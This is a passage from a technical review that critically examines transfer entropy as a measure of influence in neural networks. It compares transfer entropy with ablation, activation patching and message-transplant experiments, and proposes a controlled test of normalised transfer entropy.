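In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues computed transfer entropy over the course of training. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data that comes some time after a model has fitted its training data. Their classifier was a tensor network, a type of model from quantum physics that stores its weights as a chain of small connected arrays. It had one component, called a mask, for each of three classes. One version sorted tiny images into dresses, sneakers and bags, and another classified land cover from satellite data.

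Pomarico and colleagues measured time in training sweeps, each a round of updates along the chain and back. After each sweep, they recorded every input feature's magnetisation in every mask. Magnetisation is a number between −1 and 1 that reflects how the feature contributes to the classification. They estimated transfer entropy between masks with the KSG method and averaged it over all pairs of features. In the clothing task, transfer from the sneaker mask to the dress mask stood out, and they concluded that the sneaker mask drives the dress mask.

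The evidence for this is a z-score of about 1.5 at delays of two and three sweeps, which the study describes as statistically significant, although the usual threshold is about 2. The z-score rises to 2.8 at a delay of two sweeps when the analysis keeps only strongly magnetised features, but that choice probably also favours the features that drifted most. More importantly, the z-score compares the clothing task with the land-cover task, not the measured transfer with what unconnected masks would give. The study reports no surrogate test, and it does not normalise the values, correct for drift or intervene on a mask.

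Drift alone could produce the same pattern. The sneaker mask took shape around sweep 10 and the dress mask a few sweeps later, while all three land-cover masks changed together around sweep 50. If two unconnected switches each turn on once during 50 sweeps, the first at sweep 10 and the second at sweep 13, transfer entropy with histories of one sweep is 0.045 bits from the first switch to the second and exactly zero in the other direction. If both turn on at the same sweep, transfer entropy is zero in both directions. The staggered case resembles the "causal hierarchy" that Pomarico and colleagues found in the clothing task, and the simultaneous case resembles the flat result for land cover.

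The masks are probably connected, since they share most of the arrays in the chain, and the sneaker mask may influence the dress mask. But each mask went through essentially one transition, and averaging over more than a thousand pairs of features does not turn that into many independent observations. A much better test would be to delay the sneaker mask's development and check whether the dress mask also develops later.

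### Transfer entropy inside the training algorithm

Some researchers use transfer entropy to change how a network learns. Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter used it to decide where to add feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó report that a small network with such feedback could match results that otherwise required large feedforward networks. In a later version, a genetic algorithm tuned the strength of the feedback, so the improvement cannot be credited to transfer entropy alone.

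Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan (2025), in *Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks*, review their own methods, most of which adjust the size of each weight update. Their basic rule is

change in weight = −η · (gradient of the loss) · (1 − te)

where η is the learning rate and te is the transfer entropy computed between the two neurons that the weight connects. A te between 0 and 1 makes the update smaller. The intention is to leave a connection alone if it already transfers information well, although one passage of the review describes the opposite, a larger update for a large te.

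Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie introduced the rule in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2020). They treated the sequence of training samples as time. They recorded a 1 whenever a neuron's output exceeded a threshold and a 0 otherwise, then computed transfer entropy from each neuron to the neurons in the layer before it, with a lag of one sample. They trained the network once to obtain the te values, then trained it again using those values.

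This choice of time is strange for a feedforward network. The lag means one neuron's response to a sample has to predict another neuron's response to the next sample. But in a feedforward network, the previous sample can affect the next response only through the weight update in between. If the samples come in random order, the true transfer should be close to zero apart from drift.

Andonie and colleagues found that long series from large datasets gave a te between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, which was too small to affect training. For unrelated binary signals with histories of one step, Kirkley's approximation gives an average estimated te of 1/N nats for N observations, or 10⁻⁴ for ten thousand samples and 10⁻⁶ for a million. The larger values from short series, which were useful in training, may therefore be mostly estimation error.

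Some te values in the 2020 experiments were negative and others were as large as 6. The transfer entropy to a binary target lies between 0 and 1 bit, so these values cannot be averages of the kind Schreiber defined. Moldovan and colleagues attribute the negative values to noisy outputs and limited samples. A te of 6 makes the factor −5. This reverses the weight update and multiplies its size by five, which seems unlikely to protect a useful connection.

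The method seemed to speed up learning. On a small problem, outputting 1 when two inputs differ, it needed about 62 epochs (passes through the training data) on average, compared with about 250 for ordinary training. (The paper prints 349.9 for ordinary training, but the ten runs it lists average 249.9, and none could exceed 300.) It needed fewer epochs on all ten standard datasets tested, with higher accuracy on six and lower accuracy on four. However, Moldovan and colleagues note that ordinary training learns the small problem faster at a higher learning rate than the one they used for the comparison.

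Multiplying updates by 1 − te changes their size, which might improve performance whatever te measures, so better performance would not show that te measures influence. Moldovan and colleagues list a control run in which every connection gets the same te, but give no results for it. Shuffling the te values among the connections would be another good control, because it keeps the same mix of update sizes but removes any relation between the values and the neurons.

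Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, adapted the method to larger image classifiers. They used only the last two layers and computed transfer entropy over sliding windows of 90 to 4,000 samples. The table compares training with and without transfer entropy.

| Dataset | Epochs to target accuracy, with te | Without | Training time with te (seconds) | Without |
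|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6 | 10,550 | 492 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 | 28 | 1,720 | 1,162 |
| STL-10 | 5 | 7 | 128 | 53 |
| SVHN | 9 | 11 | 4,587 | 5,369 |
| USPS | 3 | 3 | 1,138 | 102 |

The method reduced training by one to five epochs on four datasets, but it saved time only on SVHN. Training failed to converge when te was applied to convolutional layers, and adding te to a network already trained without it gave inconsistent results. The te values jumped at the start of every epoch, when the order of the samples changed, which suggests that they reflect the order of the data at least as much as the network's connections. Short windows were used to save computing time, though they also limit how much drift each estimate contains. Neither version normalises te by an entropy or uses a surrogate test.

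A variant for graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, computes transfer entropy between the feature lists of two nodes. These lists are not time series, so the "next state" is apparently just the next feature in the list. Andonie and colleagues report higher accuracy than the standard method on six of nine datasets, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest, 3.6 percentage points on Cora, needs checking because the standard method's score there is identical to its score on Cornell and may be a copying error.

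Andonie and colleagues also found that transfer entropy between adjacent layers fell during training while accuracy rose, and they take this as evidence that the network was compressing its input and discarding irrelevant information. That is possible, but they also say that the share of 1s in their thresholded series changes during training and directly affects the result. As in the binary model, a change in that share alone can lower transfer entropy while the coupling stays the same. The rise in accuracy adds little support for compression, since almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. Plotting the entropy of the source layer's thresholded activations next to the transfer entropy would at least show whether both fell.

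## Interventions on modules compared with information-flow measures

A researcher can find out whether one module of a trained network drives another by changing the first module's output and running the network again. Such experiments provide a standard for judging measures computed from recordings alone. Several groups have made this comparison, but with information measures other than transfer entropy.

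### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a module's output, usually by replacing it with zeros, while the rest of the network runs as normal. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input, the donor, and saves the module's output. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the recipient, and replaces the module's output with the saved one.

Both methods test directly whether the source drives the target, because they set the source to another value and record how the target responds. If the network is deterministic, two runs on the same input differ only in the researcher's change, so that change must cause any difference downstream. In the hidden coin example, overwriting X would leave Y unchanged, which correctly shows that X does not drive Y.

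Researchers can also intervene on a single route. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) blocked attention from chosen positions to one earlier token in selected layers and left every other connection alone. Most studies instead change a module's whole output and measure the network's final answer, so the effect they report includes all the processing between the module and that answer.

The effect of an intervention can depend on what replaces the module's output. Suppose a module always outputs 5. Transfer entropy from it is zero because its output never varies, yet replacing the 5 with a zero may change the target greatly. Resample ablation instead substitutes the module's output on another input, which changes nothing here because that output is also 5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) used this method on language models, with replacements from 15 other prompts. Resample ablation is a fairer comparison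 with transfer entropy, since both depend on how the module varies on ordinary inputs.

For the same reason, source entropy also confounds the average effect of resampling. In the binary model, a randomly drawn replacement differs from the original half the time if the source is a fair coin, but only about 2% of the time if the source is 1 in 1% of steps. The average change in the target's probability of being 1 is therefore 0.4 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, although the copying rule is the same. The confound disappears only if the researcher compares source changes of the same size, such as switching the source from 0 to 1.

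### Information flow and pruning

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) made an early and unusually direct comparison in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* They measured how much information each part of a small network carried about a chosen variable, then removed connections to see whether the measure predicted the effect of removing them.

They call the chosen variable the message, M. For a unit V, they define the flow of information about M as

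F(V) = the maximum of I(M; activation of V | activations of S) over all sets S of units in the same layer

Taking the maximum counts information that V carries only in combination with other units, as in the two-coin example. For each outgoing connection, F(V) is multiplied by the absolute value of the connection's weight.

Transfer entropy measures how much one signal's past adds to the prediction of another signal, regardless of what the information is about. The flow measure identifies where in the network information about the message M is available, without using a target signal or a past. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) developed the underlying framework in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* because measures such as transfer entropy do not reveal what an influence is about. They cite their earlier finding that, in some networks with feedback, Granger causality can be larger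 in the direction opposite to the message's travel.

Using a message also avoids the infinite values that transfer entropy can take in a network without noise. If M is a balanced yes-or-no label, no unit can carry more than 1 bit about it. To estimate the flow, Venkatesh and colleagues trained classifiers to guess M from the activations. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the activations hold at least 0.53 bits about M. Differences between such estimates give the conditional values. The maximum is harder to compute for large layers, because each extra unit doubles the number of sets to check.

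The experiments concerned fairness. In one, networks learned to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and income in the data was linked to sex. Venkatesh and colleagues measured the flow of information about the true label, which should support accuracy, and about the person's sex, which should produce bias. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights, removed one connection at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and in how much the output revealed about sex. They repeated this procedure on synthetic data and on images of digits, using a different protected attribute.

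The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change after its removal. A negative value means that removing connections with more flow tended to cause larger drops.

| Data and network | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
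| Census, two hidden layers | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

Information flow explains at most about 59% of the variation in the effect of removing a connection. In the digit network, it explains less than 4% in every layer. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection from a larger network rarely matters much. They attribute the weak results in the last layer to the two output units carrying the same information, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact.

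The measure worked better for choosing groups of connections. In the synthetic task, gradually weakening the connections with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow cut bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. Weakening those with the lowest ratio increased bias. In a test on the census data, weakening randomly chosen connections gave results between the two. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that information flow can suggest targets for intervention. This is fair for small networks, but the correlations are too weak to rank individual connections reliably.

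They also describe two ways in which information flow and the effect of removing a unit can differ, even with perfect estimates. A unit may carry a lot of information about M while all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it has no effect on the output. Conversely, a unit that carries no information about M may control whether M reaches the output. Suppose the next unit outputs M + W if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, where M is 0 or 1 and W is unrelated to M. M passes when W is 0, but the output is always zero when W is below −1. Removing W's unit sets W to 0, so M passes every time.

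Multiplying the flow by the weight solves the case with zero weights but makes the measure depend on how activations are scaled. Multiplying a unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither these networks' outputs nor the effect of removing any connection, but it cuts the weighted flow to a tenth. Removing a connection with a large weight also tends to have a larger effect, whatever information the connection carries, and the study does not report how well the weights alone would have predicted the effects.

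### Later comparisons with ablation

Other studies have compared ablation with measures of redundancy and synergy. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) pointed out that two neurons can both score as important by mutual information even if they carry the same information and the network may not need both. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) trained small networks to compute logic functions and removed neurons one after another. Neurons with high synergy mattered more than the rest, especially for XOR. Training with dropout made the networks more redundant, so they tolerated the loss of more low-synergy neurons.

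Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues extended this to language models, using the time-lagged decomposition of attention-head activity described earlier. They ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant and ablated them in that order. This changed the model's next-token predictions more than ablating heads in random order did. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. Disturbing the redundant heads did the least damage.

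*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* cites these results as evidence that synergistic heads are causally necessary for tasks that require integration. The ablations show that the selected heads matter, but the effect could be due to depth as much as synergy, because synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers while the random heads come from the whole network. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would separate the two explanations. Also, each head's synergy score is an average over its pairings with all other heads, so the ablations could not test whether one particular head drives another.

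A simpler activity measure, how concentrated a head's attention is, did not predict the effect of ablation in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data. Two heads in the first layer both concentrated their attention on a few positions, but ablating one had a large effect and ablating the other had almost none.

### Small activity, large contribution

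In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared each unit's activity with its effect on the output of a 36-unit echo state network. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the units into an output. The task was to continue a chaotic signal without further input.

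To measure a unit's contribution, they used the Shapley value from game theory. They removed many different combinations of units, compared the network's output with and without the unit in question each time, and averaged the differences. With 36 units there are about 69 billion combinations, so they tested only a sample. The contributions of all the units add up to the network's output at every time step.

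A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution to the output. One unit's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, very low compared with the others, but its contribution was large. Across units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The output weights partly explain this, since a large weight can turn a small fluctuation into a large effect. Removing a unit also changes how the remaining units interact.

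In a network that generates a chaotic signal, small disturbances tend to grow, which may exaggerate the contribution of quiet units. However, Fakhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a second network that produced regular waves. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) has since applied the same kind of analysis to deep networks.

These results are evidence against judging influence by the size of a unit's activity, but they do not show that transfer entropy would fail in the same way, because it does not change when activity is rescaled. Transfer entropy would probably have had a different problem, because the network ran without noise or input. A long enough record of one unit's past might predict its next state almost perfectly, and transfer entropy to that unit would then be close to zero, as it is between signals that copy each other.

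An earlier study by members of the same group, *Causal influences decouple from their underlying network structure in echo state networks*, used lesions to measure how each unit affects every other unit. In a well-tuned network, these effects depended little on which units were directly connected, because much of the influence travelled through intermediate units. In a poorly tuned network with the same wiring, the direct connections determined the effects. A researcher who has the wiring diagram therefore still needs to specify whether "drive" means the effect of one link or the total effect over all paths.

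### Transplanting a message

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about what one module does with another's output. He and Wu built a 6.9-million-parameter language model whose modules can communicate only through a shared workspace. One module reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. The model needs both sets of records to answer "Where is the football?"

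The four main models correctly answered 98% of questions that required combining the two sets of records. When He and Wu set everything that the modules received from the workspace to zero, accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points. On questions that needed only one module, it fell by at most 2.3 points. This channel therefore matters for combining the records, but the ablation does not show what passes through it.

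The object module might send the name of the person holding the football, which the location module then uses to look up where that person is. He and Wu call this recombination. Or the message might already contain the final location, which the location module just passes on. They call this relay. Cutting the channel ruins the answer in both cases.

To distinguish them, He and Wu took a message from one input and inserted it into another. Suppose that Jeff is holding the football in the recipient input, where the records put him in the room and Bill in the hospital. In the donor input, the holder is Bill, and his location is the kitchen. A location module outputs "room" if it ignores the inserted message, "kitchen" if it relays the donor's answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in the recipient input's records.

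With the transplant, the models gave the answer expected from recombination in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The transplanted message acts by changing which record the location module looks up. When He and Wu left the message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original output returned in all but one case.

He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch, in which the donor's answer and the recombined answer were the same, shifted both models to that answer in all 512 cases. With donors chosen so that the two answers differed, one model relayed in 511 of 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. The test also correctly identified the computation in all 4,096 cases from reference networks built to either relay or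 recombine.

In another experiment, He and Wu added a second route between the two modules and trained two models with the workspace switched off half the time. Before any intervention, the models answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly. Zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6. Transplanting a message still changed 76 and 134 outputs to the recombined answer, while random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. Zeroing alone might therefore have led a researcher to underestimate how much the models used the workspace. Replacing its contents with those from another input had a larger effect than zeroing, reducing the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, probably because training had prepared the models for zeros but not for misleading messages.

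Most of this evidence comes from small models built for the purpose. He and Wu also tried the transplant on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model, at a point where it writes a name and later looks up that name in a table. The transplant raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, a clear effect but much less complete than in the small models.

### What transfer entropy could have distinguished

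He and Wu did not compute transfer entropy, so the following calculation is an inference about an idealised version of their task. In this version, four people occupy four locations in a random arrangement, and each person is equally likely to hold the football.

The message has an entropy of 2 bits whether it is the final location or a person's name. The location determines the answer by itself, while the name determines it once the location records are known. The transfer entropy result depends on whether the analyst includes those records in the target's past.

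| Computation | Transfer entropy with records included (bits) | Transfer entropy with records left out (bits) | Answer after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 2 | 2 | The donor's |
| Recombination | 2 | 0 | The recombined one |

Relay and recombination have the same transfer entropy when the records are included, and both normalised values are 1. When the records are left out, the transfer entropy for recombination is zero, because a name alone gives no information about a location that changes from input to input. An analyst might then conclude that the message has no effect, although changing it changes the answer every time.

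Computing both values would separate relay from recombination in this ideal case. In practice, the analyst would have to know to include the records in the target's past, because the location module's recorded state may hold only what it has looked up so far. Reliable estimates are also difficult to get because each real message is a list of 640 numbers.

The same task shows the source-entropy confound. If Jeff held the football in 97% of inputs and the other three people in 1% each, transfer entropy with the records included would fall from 2 bits to 0.24. The transplant test would still work. Both normalised values would remain 1, but only because the idealised answer contains no errors, just as the button presses completely determined the lamp's state.

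Transfer entropy would also have been an unreliable guide to the second route. If the workspace and the other route carried the same content, transfer entropy from the workspace would be high whether or not the location module used the workspace. Conditioning on the other route would reduce it to zero in both cases.

### Where interventions can mislead

He and Wu's second route is an example of a general problem with ablation. *The Hydra Effect* describes self-repair in language models, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. A small effect after ablation can therefore mean either that the module does nothing or that other components compensated for its loss.

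Patching can err in the opposite direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components is enough to change the result, although the network doesn't need any particular one of them. For example, suppose a target is 1 whenever at least one of two inputs is 1. Removing either input has no effect when both are 1, but patching a 1 into either changes the target when both are 0. Both results are correct, because removal tests whether an input is necessary and patching tests whether it is sufficient.

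Interventions can also put a network into states it never reaches on its own. Replacing a module's output with zeros may give it a value far from anything it normally produces. Activations from a real donor avoid this for the patched module, but they may still form an unusual combination with the rest of the recipient's activations. The risk is greater when the researcher trains a patch to produce a particular answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that patching one learned direction in a network's activations moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole layer. The extra effect came from training the patch, so the study recommends whole-state patching as the reference.

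The results of an intervention also depend on the choice of inputs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) notes that a unit's effect can depend strongly on the input and on the activity of other units. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes attention heads that a model needs for a task and whose activity reveals the task, but patching that activity into another prompt does not transfer the task. As a control, it uses donor prompts that have the same answer but require a different computation. If patching from those prompts changes the output just as much, the original patch probably transferred the answer rather than the computation.

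An intervention therefore gives reliable evidence that one module drives another for a particular change, on particular inputs, with the rest of the network in a particular state. Transfer entropy averages over whatever states occurred. A fair comparison requires the same inputs and the same downstream module for both.

### A test for normalised transfer entropy

None of these comparisons varied the source's entropy while keeping the coupling fixed, which a test of the normalisations requires. This is easy to do in an artificial network, because researchers can freeze the weights and choose the inputs.

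The simplest version would use a small recurrent network with two modules, one link between them, and noise of known size in the target to keep transfer entropy finite. With the weights frozen, the researcher would change the inputs so that the source has high entropy in one recording and low entropy in another. For each recording, they would set the source to two fixed values, starting from the same set of target states each time, and measure the difference in the target's next state. That difference should stay the same across recordings.

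Further conditions would test the other errors described so far.

| What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | Correct result for a measure of coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Source entropy, through the inputs | Link and target noise | No change |
| Strength of the link | Source statistics and target noise | Changes with the intervention effect |
| Target noise | Link and source statistics | No change |
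| Source variation that the target ignores | Link and the variation it transmits | No change |
| Link removed, common driver added | Source statistics | Zero |

Every recording should have the same length, because estimation bias depends on the amount of data. Pairs of modules from separate networks would show how large the estimates are when there is no influence.

In the Gaussian model, doubling the coupling changes transfer entropy exactly as much as doubling the source's standard deviation. Once the analyst z-scores the source, recordings from the two cases have identical statistics, so the model predicts that no measure computed from them can tell the cases apart, whatever normaliser it uses. Sorting the source values into equal-count bins causes the same problem. To pass the test, a measure has to keep the source's original units, as capacity does when the analyst fixes the range of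 source values.

A simulation in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* comes close to this design. The study found that a measure computed from resting brain activity accurately predicted the effects of electrical stimulation. To check the method, it simulated three units driving a group of 100 through one-way connections of known strength, and varied the noise and common inputs. Adding recordings with the same connection strength but different source entropy would make this simulation a test of the confound.

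In larger models, the weights could help select links for the test. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates how closely the directions one component writes to match those another reads from. This coupling coefficient uses only the weights, so the entropy of the inputs cannot affect it. To check the method, Wang ablated a group of heads that it had identified as closely connected, and the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy patterns from its prompt.

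The coefficient cannot replace the intervention. It divides by the overall size of both sets of weights, so doubling everything a component writes leaves it unchanged. It also describes connections that the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them on a given input. A researcher could use it to find pairs of heads with similar alignment but different source entropies. Patching a change of the same size into each source would then show whether normalised transfer entropy ranks the links in the same order as the measured effects.
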